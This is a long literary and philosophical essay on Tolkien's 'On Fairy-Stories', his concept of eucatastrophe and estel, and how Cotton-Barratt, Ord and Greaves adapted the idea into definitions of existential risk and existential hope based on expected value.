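# Tolkien's "On Fairy-Stories", eucatastrophe and existential hope

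## Tolkien's essay: what fairy-stories are and what they are for

A eucatastrophe is a sudden joyous turn in a story, from expected disaster to deliverance. The word first appeared in print in 1947, when J.R.R. Tolkien, the Oxford philologist who wrote *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*, published an enlarged text of his 1939 lecture *On Fairy Stories*. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two Oxford researchers, borrowed it to name the opposite of an existential catastrophe, and called the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope". The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, later adopted both terms for a program in which it asks people to picture good futures. Tolkien used the word more narrowly, near the end of a long argument about fairy-stories.

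### The lecture and the printed text

Tolkien spoke at the University of St Andrews in Scotland on 8 March 1939, according to Shippey in *The Monsters and the Critics and other essays*. Some printings of the essay give the year as 1938 or 1940, but Michelson (2012) points out in *The Development of J.R.R. Tolkien's Ideas on Fairy-stories* that both are wrong. The lecture series honored Andrew Lang, the folklorist who published twelve Fairy Books with his wife between 1889 and 1910, each named for a color. The university had wanted Tolkien for 1940–41, but in October 1938 it asked him to take the first slot because neither of the two men ahead of him could.

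Tolkien was struggling with the sequel to *The Hobbit* at the time. The book had sold very well since September 1937 and his publisher wanted another, but in July 1938 he wrote that he no longer liked the sequel and had no idea what to do with it. Years later, in letters that Michelson quotes, he blamed the trouble on having written down to children in *The Hobbit*, and said that thinking the matter through for the lecture had only helped *The Lord of the Rings*. He was the twelfth Lang lecturer and, according to Flieger in *On Fairy Stories*, the first to discuss Lang's work on folklore and fairy tales.

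The war seems to have stopped Oxford University Press from printing the lecture, and Tolkien used the delay to expand it. It came out in 1947 in *Essays Presented to Charles Williams*, a memorial volume for a friend, and he made light revisions in 1964.

Garth (2025) has shown that the running text of Manuscript B was the script Tolkien read from at St Andrews in 1939, which scholars had long believed lost. The longest newspaper report of the lecture follows corrections that Tolkien made in the manuscript, and the look of its pages explains most of the reporter's mistakes. Verlyn Flieger and Douglas Anderson, who edited the surviving manuscripts in 2008, had taken the shorter Manuscript A for a draft of the lecture and the longer Manuscript B for the expansion of 1943. Largely on that basis, Michelson listed eucatastrophe, the Secondary World and Secondary Belief among the ideas that Tolkien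 added after the lecture. His list therefore needs to be redone. Tolkien certainly had the word "eucatastrophe" by November 1944, when he explained it in a letter to his son Christopher.

### What counts as a fairy-story

In the essay, Tolkien asks what fairy-stories are, where they come from and what use they are. He looks for a definition in the *Oxford English Dictionary* but finds little help. It had no entry for "fairy-story", and its Supplement defined "fairy-tale" as a tale about fairies, an incredible story or a falsehood. The last two senses would include almost anything. He finds the first too narrow for the way people use the word, since few of the stories in Lang's *Blue Fairy Book* even mention a fairy. He also rejects the idea that fairies are tiny, which he attributes to literary fashion, and particularly to Michael Drayton's poem *Nymphidia*, in which a knight rides an earwig.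 He would sooner apply the term "fairy-story" to the story of King Arthur's court, whose characters are full-sized, than to Drayton's poem.

Tolkien himself defines a fairy-story as one that "touches on or uses" Faërie, the realm or state in which fairies have their being, whatever else its author intends, such as satire, adventure or a moral. Faërie also contains the sea, the sun, trees, bread and wine, and human beings when they are under enchantment. He thinks most good fairy-stories are about humans who wander into it or along its edges. He declines to say what Faërie is, but the nearest word he can find is "Magic", of a peculiar mood. An author may make fun of anything in the tale, he adds, except the magic.

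Tolkien therefore excludes many stories. Gulliver's voyage to Lilliput is a traveler's tale, because its marvels lie in our own world, hidden only by distance. Lewis Carroll's Alice books don't qualify because Alice wakes up. People who love Faërie want imagined wonders to be real outside anyone's mind, and a writer who explains the wonders away as a dream denies them that. Tolkien also excludes beast-fables such as *Reynard the Fox* and *The Three Little Pigs*. Talking animals in real fairy-stories answer an old human wish to speak with other living things, which beast-fables ignore because their animals are human characters in disguise, used for satire or preaching.

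This definition is easy to attack. Tolkien rejects the dictionary's sense because it does not fit usage, but then he overrules usage himself, since Lang and his readers plainly did call the stories he excludes fairy tales. He also defines one term by another that he says nobody can define. His drafts make the exclusions look weaker. In *Tolkien On Fairy-stories*, a review of the Flieger and Anderson edition, Fisher (2008) found Tolkien much vaguer in Manuscript A about why beast-fables and travelers' tales should be excluded. There he seemed mainly to want a manageable number of stories, and remarked that such tales "do not come in my department", so he seems to have chosen the exclusions before he had a principle for them.

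I don't think any of this is fatal, and Tolkien half concedes it.

Tolkien calls the borders of fairy-story "inevitably dubious". He allows that the Eloi and Morlocks of H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine* have a better claim to inclusion than the Lilliputians, and says that a story comes closer to fairy-story the better it satisfies certain very old desires. This makes his definition more a standard for judging stories than a way to mark off a genre. It also makes his later claims about what every "complete" fairy-story contains hard to refute. If someone cites Charles Perrault's *Little Red Riding Hood*, which ends when the wolf eats the girl, Tolkien can reply that the tale is incomplete.

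### Where the stories come from

Flieger describes the two Victorian theories that dominated the second question. Max Müller, a comparative philologist, held that the figures of myth began as names for things in the sky. Over the centuries the ideas behind the names dwindled into gods, then into heroes, and finally into the characters of nursery tales. Müller called mythology a "disease of language". Lang opposed him with an anthropological theory. He held that the stories came down from savage rituals, and that the way to understand them was to study peoples the Victorians called primitive.

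Tolkien thinks Müller has things almost backwards, and that it would be nearer the truth to call modern European languages a disease of mythology. His test case is Thor, whose name means thunder and whose hammer is easy to read as lightning. But the Thor of the Norse poems is also a red-bearded, loud, bad-tempered farmer who is not very clever, and that personality could only have come from a person, not from the weather. Tolkien considers it close to meaningless to ask whether the thunder or the farmer came first, because the farmer appeared when the thunder got a voice and a face.

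Tolkien is more patient with Lang's school. He grants that folklorists may study stories for evidence of old customs, as long as they don't mistake this for an account of the story. When they call two tales built on the same motif "the same story", he answers that the coloring, the details and the general drift are what count. He borrows an image from George Dasent, a translator of Norse tales, to say that readers should be content with the soup and not ask to see the bones that went into it. Where a prohibition in a tale does go back to a real taboo, he argues that tellers kept it after the taboo had died because they felt its force in the story. This is a good explanation of why the prohibition survived, but it leaves Lang's theory of origins largely intact. Tolkien does not seem to mind, since he calls origins the least important of his three questions.

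Tolkien's own proposal concerns grammar. The human mind can distinguish the green of grass from the grass itself, and once it has the adjective, it can apply it to other things. Someone who can take green from grass and red from blood can put a deadly green on a man's face, or hot fire in the belly of a cold worm. At that point, Tolkien writes, "Faerie begins; Man becomes a sub-creator." On this view, stories also spread by borrowing and inheritance, but both eventually lead back to an inventor.

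### Sub-creation and belief

Before Tolkien says what fairy-stories are for, he argues that they don't belong especially to children. Adults moved them to the nursery, he says, as they move shabby furniture to the playroom, because they no longer wanted them. Lang had credited children with an "unblunted edge of belief" and reported that their great question is "Is it true?" Tolkien remembers no special wish to believe. He very much wanted dragons, though not near his house, and did not care whether such things could happen. When children ask if a story is true, he thinks, they mostly want to know what kind of story it is.

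Tolkien argues that a successful story-maker makes a Secondary World that the reader's mind can enter. What the author relates is true in the sense that it agrees with the laws of that world, and the reader believes it while inside. Tolkien calls this Secondary Belief. If disbelief arises, the story has failed, and the reader is back in the Primary World, looking at the Secondary World from outside. Tolkien thinks the usual phrase for belief in a story, "willing suspension of disbelief", describes what a reader has to do after this failure, if politeness or circumstance keeps him there. He illustrates the difference with cricket. A real enthusiast at a match is enchanted, but Tolkien, who is not one, has to suspend disbelief and needs some other motive to stay interested, such as a preference for dark blue over light.

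Tolkien separates Imagination, the power of forming images, from Art, which gives the images "the inner consistency of reality". Art links Imagination to the finished result, sub-creation. By Fantasy he means this art together with a quality of strangeness. Anyone who has language can say "the green sun", and many people can picture one, but making a world in which a green sun is credible takes labor, thought and "a kind of elvish craft". The less the images resemble the world we know, the harder this becomes. Fantasy therefore requires a clear understanding of what is real, and Tolkien observes that if people could not tell frogs from men, nobody would have told stories about frog-kings.

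Tolkien's evidence here is mostly his own memory and taste, and a reader who does feel some effort in believing a very good fantasy could reasonably disagree with him. But he keeps his two kinds of belief distinct. Readers of a fairy-story never mistake it for the Primary World, whereas he imagines a "Faërian drama", a play put on by elves, so vivid that the human spectator does, and he calls that spectator deluded.

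The "sub-" in sub-creation is theological. As Flieger explains, God made the Primary World and human makers work beneath him. Tolkien was a Roman Catholic, and his final reason for defending fantasy as a human right is that we make because a Maker made us in his own image. How much of the theory fails if there is no Maker? Alison Milbank, quoted in Bowes's *A Reading of Tolkien's 'On Fairy Stories'* (2015), thinks it "well-nigh impossible to write non-theistic fantasy", because inventing any world gives it an intending creator. That argument seems to prove too little, since it shows only that an invented world has an author and leaves open whether the author's own world has one.

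An atheist can accept all of Tolkien's account of Secondary Belief, which requires only a writer, a reader and a consistent set of laws. An atheist can also accept his plainer defense, that fantasy is a natural activity and does reason no harm. But an atheist has to give up the claim of right, and with it the suggestion that a made world may share in the truth of the real one. Tolkien relies on that suggestion when he discusses the joyous turn, or eucatastrophe. Critics disagree about how far an unbeliever can follow him there. Jane Chance wrote that only Christians will believe in the eucatastrophe. Bowes rejects this, citing a passage in which Tolkien describes Faërie as an unpossessive love of all things.

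### Recovery and Escape

Tolkien says that fairy-stories have the value of any good literature and also offer four things to a special degree: Fantasy, Recovery, Escape and Consolation. He says adults need these more than children do.

Recovery, for Tolkien, means regaining a clear view of familiar things. He thinks they go dull because we have appropriated them, locked them in a hoard and stopped looking at them. A reader who has met the centaur and the dragon may suddenly see sheep, dogs and horses again. G.K. Chesterton had a simpler method, which he named "Mooreeffoc" after the word "Coffee-room" as Dickens saw it from the wrong side of a glass door. Tolkien likes this method but thinks it can only make old things look odd. Someone who makes a new thing learns what the material is like, and Tolkien says fairy-stories first showed him the wonder of stone, wood, iron, bread and wine.

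Tolkien is angrier when he defends Escape. Critics used "escapist" as a term of contempt, and he asks why anyone should scorn a prisoner who tries to get out, or who talks about something other than jailers and walls. He says the critics have confused "the Escape of the Prisoner with the Flight of the Deserter", and he compares them to a Nazi party spokesman who calls it treachery to leave the Reich.

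Tolkien takes his examples from the machine age. A story-teller who leaves out electric street-lamps may simply think them ugly, and to the objection that the lamps have come to stay, Tolkien replies that fairy-stories have more permanent things to deal with, such as lightning. An Oxford colleague had welcomed "mass-production robot factories" nearby because they brought the university into contact with real life. Tolkien finds it curious to call motor-cars more alive than dragons, and cannot convince himself that the roof of Bletchley station is more real than the clouds. Some of this is grumbling, but he also calls machine-guns and bombs the natural products of factories, and says that a rational person may, after reflection, condemn the whole line of development.

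Tolkien's distinction between the prisoner and the deserter shows that escape can be honorable, but it doesn't settle which of the two a given reader is. That depends on what he is running from and whether he had a duty to stay. Tolkien seems to have known this, because he wrote in a draft of the lecture, quoted by Michelson, that to judge an escape "we must know from what we are escaping". Dislike of street-lamps is a weak reason to call the modern world a prison. A critic could also say that someone who reads about elves while his neighbors go hungry is a deserter. Tolkien's best reply is that disgust may lead to action, and that the escapist might "rouse men to pull down the street-lamps".

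Tolkien's argument is stronger when he turns to older escapes, which have nothing to do with engines. People have always wanted to escape hunger, pain, injustice and death, and to swim free as a fish, fly without noise and talk with animals. Fairy-stories partly satisfy these wishes in imagination. The oldest and deepest is the wish for the Escape from Death, though he adds that few lessons in the stories are clearer than the burden of endless life, and he supposes that the elves tell stories about the Escape from Deathlessness.

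Satisfying ancient desires in this way is one kind of Consolation, the last item on Tolkien's list. He thought another kind, which depends on how the story ends, was far more important.

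## Eucatastrophe: the sudden joyous turn and what it requires

The second kind of Consolation is the happy ending, and Tolkien comes close to saying that every complete fairy-story must have one. He calls tragedy the true form and highest function of drama, and says the opposite is true of fairy-story. He knew of no word for this opposite, so he coined "eucatastrophe" from the Greek *eu*, "good", and "catastrophe". The term is less contradictory than it sounds, because literary critics had long used "catastrophe" for the turn that resolves a play's plot. Flieger describes eucatastrophe as an upward turn that reverses the downward turn of Greek tragedy.

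English already had "comedy" as an opposite of tragedy, and Tolkien doesn't explain why he needed another word. Perhaps he wanted one because a comedy can end happily without putting anyone in serious danger. Toner (2008), in *Catastrophe and Eucatastrophe*, allows that the eucatastrophic story may be a sub-genre of comedy, but one that keeps its tragic elements, and he calls it "tragedy baptized".

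It is still unclear whether Tolkien used the word "eucatastrophe" in his 1939 lecture at St Andrews. Manuscript B, which Garth identified as the lecture script, includes a version of the essay's closing passage on the Gospels, but Tolkien may have added that passage when he expanded the lecture.

### What the turn requires

Tolkien uses the phrase "happy ending" but quickly corrects it to the sudden joyous "turn", because he says no fairy-tale truly ends. In a note he compares "they lived happily ever after" to a picture frame, which deceives nobody. A eucatastrophe is therefore an event, possibly a very short one, within a story, and it leaves open how the characters get on afterwards. His example comes from the Scottish tale *The Black Bull of Norroway*. A girl has served seven years, climbed a glass hill and wrung out a bloody shirt for a man who now lies asleep. She begs him to wake and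 turn to her, and he "heard and turned to her."

Although the turn is brief, it depends on everything before it. Lang's fairy-story *Prince Prigio* is mostly frivolous, but Tolkien finds a little of the joy of eucatastrophe when dead knights come back to life, because Lang wrote that episode more seriously than the rest.

The turn also needs a real chance of disaster. Tolkien calls sorrow and failure "dyscatastrophe", and says the joy of deliverance depends on their being possible. Flieger adds that the threat must be imminent and believable. But a reader who knows that fairy-stories end happily should find the threat hard to believe. The best answer is Tolkien's account of Secondary Belief. The danger has to be real by the laws of the story's world, whatever the reader knows about the genre. Tolkien's own experience fits this, since he felt the joy when he reread *The Hobbit*, even though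 he knew how it ended.

Tolkien also calls the turn a "sudden and miraculous grace: never to be counted on to recur". For a Catholic, grace is a gift from God that nobody can earn. The article *Eucatastrophe* in the online encyclopedia Tolkien Gateway describes the victory as usually coming by grace rather than heroic effort. The characters still have to make the effort, but they have no right to count on a rescue. If a story-teller sent one whenever the plot needed it, readers would soon expect it and stop believing in the danger.

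The turn implies something quite narrow about the world. Tolkien writes that it denies "universal final defeat", and he admits that it does so in the face of much evidence. Because both adjectives limit the claim, a story may contain any number of defeats, some permanent, and still deny that everyone loses in the end. Toner points out that Christianity itself allows for a particular person's final defeat, in hell.

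Tolkien says in the essay that this joy is as poignant as grief and brings the reader close to tears. He tries to explain why in a letter of November 1944, published as no. 89. He had heard a sermon that included a story, and according to Tolkien Gateway's summary, the story seemed to be heading for a sad ending but suddenly turned happy. It moved him deeply, and he recognized the feeling he had tried to describe in the essay. Human nature, he wrote, is chained to material cause and effect, "the chain of death", and at the turn it feels relief "as if a major limb out of joint had suddenly snapped back". He thought the tears come because the joy is so like sorrow. The comparison implies that the limb was already out of joint, so Tolkien is treating the emotion as evidence about our normal condition. Someone else might attribute the same tears to the release of tension.

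### The destruction of the Ring

The fullest example is the climax of *The Lord of the Rings*. The tyrant Sauron has put much of his immense power into a ring that only the fire of Mount Doom, where he forged it, can destroy. The hobbit Frodo carries it there with his servant Sam. Gollum, who owned the Ring for centuries and still craves it, guides them part of the way and then betrays them. At the edge of the fire, Frodo gives in and claims the Ring for himself. Gollum attacks him, bites off the finger with the Ring on it, dances for joy and falls into the fire. The Ring melts and Sauron's power collapses.

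The disaster had already begun, because Frodo had failed. Some readers concluded that he was no hero. The Tolkien Estate's *Letters* describes a letter from September 1963 in which Tolkien discusses their opinion. He answered that nobody could have resisted the Ring at that point, and that Frodo had used up all his strength to reach a place where the quest could succeed.

Gollum was there to fall because several people had chosen not to kill him. Bilbo, the hero of *The Hobbit*, had a sword and a good reason to use it, but took pity on him. Frodo had once said that Gollum deserved to die, but spared him when he had the chance, and Sam did the same on the mountain shortly before the end. Their mercy made the rescue possible but did not guarantee it, and none of them could have known what would come of it. Leaving a murderous thief alive near the Ring was reckless by any ordinary calculation.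 In a letter quoted in the blog post *Tolkien and the possibility of healing*, Tolkien says that kindness to Gollum can be seen only as "a piece of folly" or as a mystical belief that pity has value in itself, even when it leads to disaster in this world.

The victory also leaves much sorrow in place. Sam wakes after the rescue, finds that the wizard Gandalf is alive, and asks whether everything sad is going to come untrue, but not all of it does. Frodo's wounds don't heal, and he says that the Shire, his home country, has been saved, but not for him. The elves leave Middle-earth, as they would have done anyway.

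### Is it a deus ex machina?

Greek theaters had a crane to lower a god onto the stage and settle the plot, and critics still call an unprepared rescue a *deus ex machina*, a god from the machine. Gollum's fall looks like one. Toner says it seemed contrived to him for many years, and the usual defenses don't satisfy him. One is that evil tends to destroy itself. He replies that this may be so, but it is still convenient that it does so in that way and at that moment. Another is Providence, but he thinks that alone doesn't answer the objection, and he asks whether we are to suppose that God pushed Gollum over the edge.

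Toner's own defense rests on a passage some 300 pages earlier. Gollum has sworn an oath to Frodo by the Ring, and Frodo warns him that the Ring will hold him to the oath and look for a way to twist it to his ruin. Frodo adds that if he put on the Ring and ordered Gollum to jump into a fire, Gollum would obey. On Mount Doom, Frodo tells Gollum that he will go into the fire if he ever touches Frodo again. Gollum then touches him again. Toner concludes that Gollum's fall, though miraculous, grows out of earlier events.

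This seems right but incomplete. A turn can surprise characters who had no right to expect it even if the author has carefully prepared for it, and a deus ex machina is bad because it lacks that preparation. But the oath and the threat only make Gollum's death fitting. They don't explain why he loses his footing at that moment, and the only ordinary cause the book gives is his dancing. Tolkien Gateway attributes the fall to Ilúvatar, the God of Tolkien's invented world. A reader who wants every outcome to follow from the characters' choices can understand the book correctly and will still be unhappy with this turn.

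The eagles are harder to defend. Giant eagles rescue people throughout Tolkien's fiction. They arrive at the last battle in *The Hobbit* when Bilbo's side is losing, and they carry Frodo and Sam off Mount Doom. No earlier act of mercy by the heroes brings them, and they come often enough to look like a grace one *can* count on. Tolkien saw the problem, and in 1958, in comments on a film treatment of *The Lord of the Rings*, he called the eagles a dangerous "machine" that he had used sparingly. Yet in letter 89 he says Bilbo's cry that the eagles are coming was the moment when his own book gave him the eucatastrophic feeling.

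The eagles reach Mount Doom after the fire has consumed the Ring, so they affect only whether two hobbits live. In *The Hobbit* they help decide the battle, and the charge of weak plotting mostly holds. Tolkien recognizes a eucatastrophe chiefly by its effect on the reader and says little about how an author should prepare one, so on his account the same turn can be both a real eucatastrophe and weak plotting.

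### The Gospels, and readers who don't believe them

Tolkien suggests that a turn in an invented story can feel like a glimpse of truth because the story draws on reality. Every sub-creator hopes to do this, he writes, and he finds it hard to see how an invented world could have "the inner consistency of reality" without in some way partaking of reality. The joy of the turn may therefore be an echo of good news in the real world, which he calls *evangelium*, a Latin word that also means "gospel".

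In the epilogue, Tolkien says the news is that the Gospels contain a fairy-story, or something larger that includes the essence of all fairy-stories, and that this one "has entered History and the primary world". He calls the birth of Christ the eucatastrophe of human history, and the Resurrection the eucatastrophe of the story that began with that birth. In letter 89, as Michelson quotes it, he insists that he doesn't mean the Gospels are *only* a fairy-story. He thinks the joy they give is the same in kind as the joy of a good fairy-tale, though much greater.

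Tolkien is explaining how the joy looks to someone who already believes. He introduces the passage as a feeling he has long had, and calls it presumptuous of him to touch on the subject. The passage is weak as an argument for Christianity. A writer's skill and knowledge of the real world seem enough to explain why an imaginary one is consistent. Tolkien also says that there is no tale people would rather find true, but that wish is at least as good a reason to check the tale carefully as to believe it.

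Toner tries to draw an argument from eucatastrophe. He contrasts Tolkien with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held in his essay *A Free Man's Worship* that the universe is indifferent to us, that everything people have made will perish with the solar system, and that the right response is proud defiance. Russell considered tragedy the most triumphant of the arts. Toner replies that tragedy is triumphant only for the audience. A person who lives through one is crushed, and in Russell's universe everyone is living through one. He thinks that once the audience has died too and nobody remains to see the heroism, the tragedy becomes merely absurd.

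Tolkien's short story *Leaf by Niggle* shows what he means. Niggle, a painter, dies before finishing his great picture of a tree. Most of the canvas goes to patch a neighbor's roof, a single painted leaf hangs for a while in a museum, the museum burns down, and everyone forgets him. On Russell's view, the story would end there. In Tolkien's second part, Niggle reaches a country beyond death and finds his tree, alive and complete. Toner argues that if we find stories of this shape truer to human life than tragedy or absurdity, we have some reason to prefer theism.

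Toner concedes in a note that his case against a godless account of life's meaning is not conclusive. Its weak point is the assumption that a life has meaning only if somebody remains to appreciate it. If Niggle's patched roof kept his neighbor dry, the later fire at the museum doesn't change that. Trusting our sense of which stories "ring true" is also somewhat circular, since people with different beliefs disagree about which ones do. In Toner's own example, Evelyn Waugh's *Brideshead Revisited*, the Catholic family ends in ruins by secular standards, but he reads the ending as a eucatastrophe because the ruin brings them back to the Church.

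An unbeliever can still keep most of the idea, because the suddenness, the real danger, the unearned rescue and the tears are all in the story. But for Tolkien the turn denies universal final defeat in the real world, whereas someone who shares Russell's cosmology can say that it does so only within the story.

### The long defeat, and two kinds of hope

Tolkien was close to a pessimist about history, despite his emphasis on the joyous turn. In a letter of 15 December 1956 (no. 195), he wrote that as a Christian, and a Roman Catholic, he did not expect history to be anything but a "long defeat", though it contained "some samples or glimpses of final victory". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the elf-queen Galadriel uses the phrase "long defeat" for her own struggle over thousands of years. An essay in the magazine Comment connects this outlook with the First World War. By 1918, when Tolkien was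 twenty-six, all but one of his close friends were dead.

Victory and defeat are therefore unequal in his fiction. Gandalf says that if Sauron wins, nobody can foresee the end of his rule while the world lasts. If Sauron loses, other evils will come, and people can only clear evil from the fields they know, so that those who live after them have clean earth to till. *Tolkien and the possibility of healing* adds that the peoples of Middle-earth forget their own history, which helps evil to return. A eucatastrophe within history delays that return, but the final victory lies outside history.

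Tolkien distinguishes two kinds of hope in the *Athrabeth Finrod ah Andreth*, a dialogue from about 1959 that his son published in 1993. Andreth, a mortal woman, asks the elf-king Finrod whether hope means expecting something good that is uncertain but has some basis in what we know. If so, she says, human beings have none. Finrod answers that the elves call this *amdir*, "looking up", and that there is a deeper kind called *estel*, "trust". Estel does not come from experience, so events cannot refute it. It rests on the belief that God will not let any enemy take his children from him.

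Błaszkiewicz (2020), in *On the Concept of Hope in the Work of J. R. R. Tolkien*, traces a similar pair back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas distinguished hope as a passion, which rises and falls with what experience makes us think possible, from hope as a virtue, which comes from God and aims at eternal happiness. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the wizard Saruman has the first kind. He works out who is likely to win, proposes joining Sauron, and says there is hope that way. Denethor, the ruler of Gondor, is a better man, but his hope also depends on the odds. When Sauron shows him how bad they are, he despairs and kills himself.

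Błaszkiewicz overstates the case in suggesting that only hopeless quests can succeed in Tolkien's world. Gandalf's plan to send the Ring to the fire is shrewd because Sauron will never imagine anyone wanting to destroy it. Estel still lets people weigh their chances, but it keeps them from giving up or turning to evil means when those chances look poor.

The obvious complaint against estel is that it asks for trust without evidence, and some of Tolkien's own characters make it. The people of the island kingdom of Númenor, who cannot accept that they must die, protest that the powers above them require "a blind trust, and a hope without assurance". They later invade the land of the immortals, and the sea swallows their island. This punishment hardly answers their complaint, but the story of Théoden, the old king of Rohan, comes closer to an answer. After years of listening to an adviser who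 told him that resistance was useless, he rides to Gondor's aid without any assurance of winning. He dies before the battle is over, but his niece Éowyn lives to call the outcome good beyond all that she had dared to hope.

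## The 2015 paper that defined existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) came to Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe" while trying to define existential risk precisely. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, their four-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticises two definitions and proposes a third, which turned out to have an opposite that needed a name. The report mentions Tolkien only in a footnote on the word's origin.

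### Existential risk and expected value

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike that kills everyone. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term, thinks such events matter so much because they destroy the whole future as well as the people alive at the time. His argument uses expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5.

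In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, that at least a billion people can live on it at a time, and that a future life counts as much as a present one. At least 10 million billion more people could then live. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who gives less weight to people who don't yet exist will get a smaller number.

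### Four definitions

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like its clarity, and recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means. But they think it identifies the wrong event as the catastrophe in their Example A. In that example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage came with the regime, after which something was bound to wipe out humanity.

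Bostrom's definition gets this case right. Besides the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, he includes "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The regime destroys that potential, so the catastrophe happens at the takeover.

Example B differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes something we have the same reasons to avoid. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute this problem to potential not being all or nothing.

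Their own definition therefore uses a quantity that comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, and they specify that the probabilities are objective.

Suppose, for example, that the future is worth 80 in expectation, life under a permanent regime is worth nothing, and an escape would restore the full 80. A regime with a 1% chance of escape reduces the expected value to 0.8. This is an existential catastrophe, and it remains one whatever happens next. If the chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 0.8 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe under the definition. The second loss is far smaller than the first, which was 79.2, but it removes all the expected value that was left.

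If humanity escapes instead, expected value goes from 0.8 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They call the chance of one an existential hope. Their definition requires none of the conditions Tolkien set for the turn in a story, though an escape from tyranny meets several of them.

The idea of a eucatastrophe depends on the move to expected value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a working paper published in *The Monist* in 2024, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) considers defining "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, a regime with a 1% chance of escape would not be a catastrophe, because that best future remains possible. Potential could also fall but never rise, because a future that was once impossible cannot become possible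 later, so there could be no existential eucatastrophes. Greaves concludes that the best reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value.

Ord returned to the older word, "potential", in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. As the research group Convergence Analysis notes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including cases where a remote chance of recovery remains. This definition settles Example B by stipulation. It is easier to explain to a general reader, but Ord doesn't specify how remote the chance must be.

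### The origin of life and the great filter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think our world has probably had at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". This proviso matters because if life was bound to appear on a planet like ours, the planet's expected value was already high before life appeared, and its arrival added little.

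Their general case is passing a "great filter", an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the fact that space looks dead. It lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through the first reproducing molecules, cells, sex and tool-using animals, to a civilization that colonizes the universe. Nothing among the billion trillion stars we could know about seems to have completed all nine steps, so at least one must be extremely improbable. If a step has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the future is worth almost nothing without it, then success multiplies the future's expected value by about a million.

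Nobody knows whether we have passed the hardest step. If the early steps were easy, the improbable one must still be ahead, and our chances of getting further are worse. Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news because it would suggest that the early steps were easy.

But would finding fossils on another planet be an existential catastrophe? The discovery might sharply lower our estimate of the future's value, even though the fossils would not have harmed us.

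### Whose probabilities count

Readers raised the same difficulty with the example of a comet in a LessWrong discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. If astronomers learn that a comet will almost certainly hit the Earth, their estimate of expected value collapses, so the discovery itself seems to be the catastrophe. One reader pointed out that we could keep expected value high by not looking for comets. One author replied that the paper specified objective probabilities to rule this out. When someone asked where such probabilities come from, he suggested something like an average over the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers, but said he hadn't worked the idea out well enough to be happy with it.

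Greaves examines the problem more thoroughly with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement has reasonable hopes of overthrowing it. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. If the public later found out, most people would say that the catastrophe had happened at the takeover, not when the public learned about it.

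A definition based on evidence can miss this. One way to measure the effect of the discovery is conditioning, which means asking what we should expect given that people have found proof of the lock-in. They would be unlikely to find proof unless the regime was permanent, so expected value falls sharply and the discovery counts as a catastrophe.

Greaves prefers another, counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what *would* happen if people found such proof, and hold fixed whatever the finding does not cause. In possible worlds where the regime could fall before the discovery, it still can afterward, and people have found misleading evidence. The probability of lock-in does not change, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

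She applies this operation to evidential probabilities, the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports. Bostrom similarly uses probability to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given current evidence.

Objective chances are the main alternative, but the chances given by fundamental physics don't work. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along. Expected value would then never change, and neither catastrophes nor eucatastrophes could occur. Greaves considers using the chances that appear in higher-level theories instead. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and that estimate makes sense whether or not physics is deterministic. These chances also give the right answer about the secret lock-in. But there are many such theories,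 from chemistry to political science, and it isn't clear which one we should use. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities for this reason, but says her argument is not watertight.

The same reasoning applies to good events. Proof that a regime is about to fall would be wonderful news, but the eucatastrophe is whatever makes it fall.

### Reducing risk and increasing hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not say how much an event must raise expected value to count as a eucatastrophe. Greaves's refined definition requires a large increase, at least comparable to the expected value humanity's future already had. The escape easily meets this requirement, since it adds 79.2 to an expected value of 0.8.

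A much smaller improvement also seems to meet the definition. If the chance of escape rose from 1% to 2%, expected value would double, from 0.8 to 1.6, but people would still live under a regime that would almost certainly last forever. Greaves mentions a stricter version in a footnote that credits Ord, requiring the increase to be many times the existing value. That version would exclude this case, but she does not choose between them.

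Her past candidates for eucatastrophes include the industrial revolution. She lists the settlement of space, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI among the possible future ones.

Greaves is less convinced by what the 2015 paper says about practice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that some people try to avert specific threats, which reduces existential risk, while others try to make the world "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come", which increases existential hope. Greaves finds it unclear how such preparation is connected to existential hope. If the obstacles are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is an indirect way to reduce existential risk.

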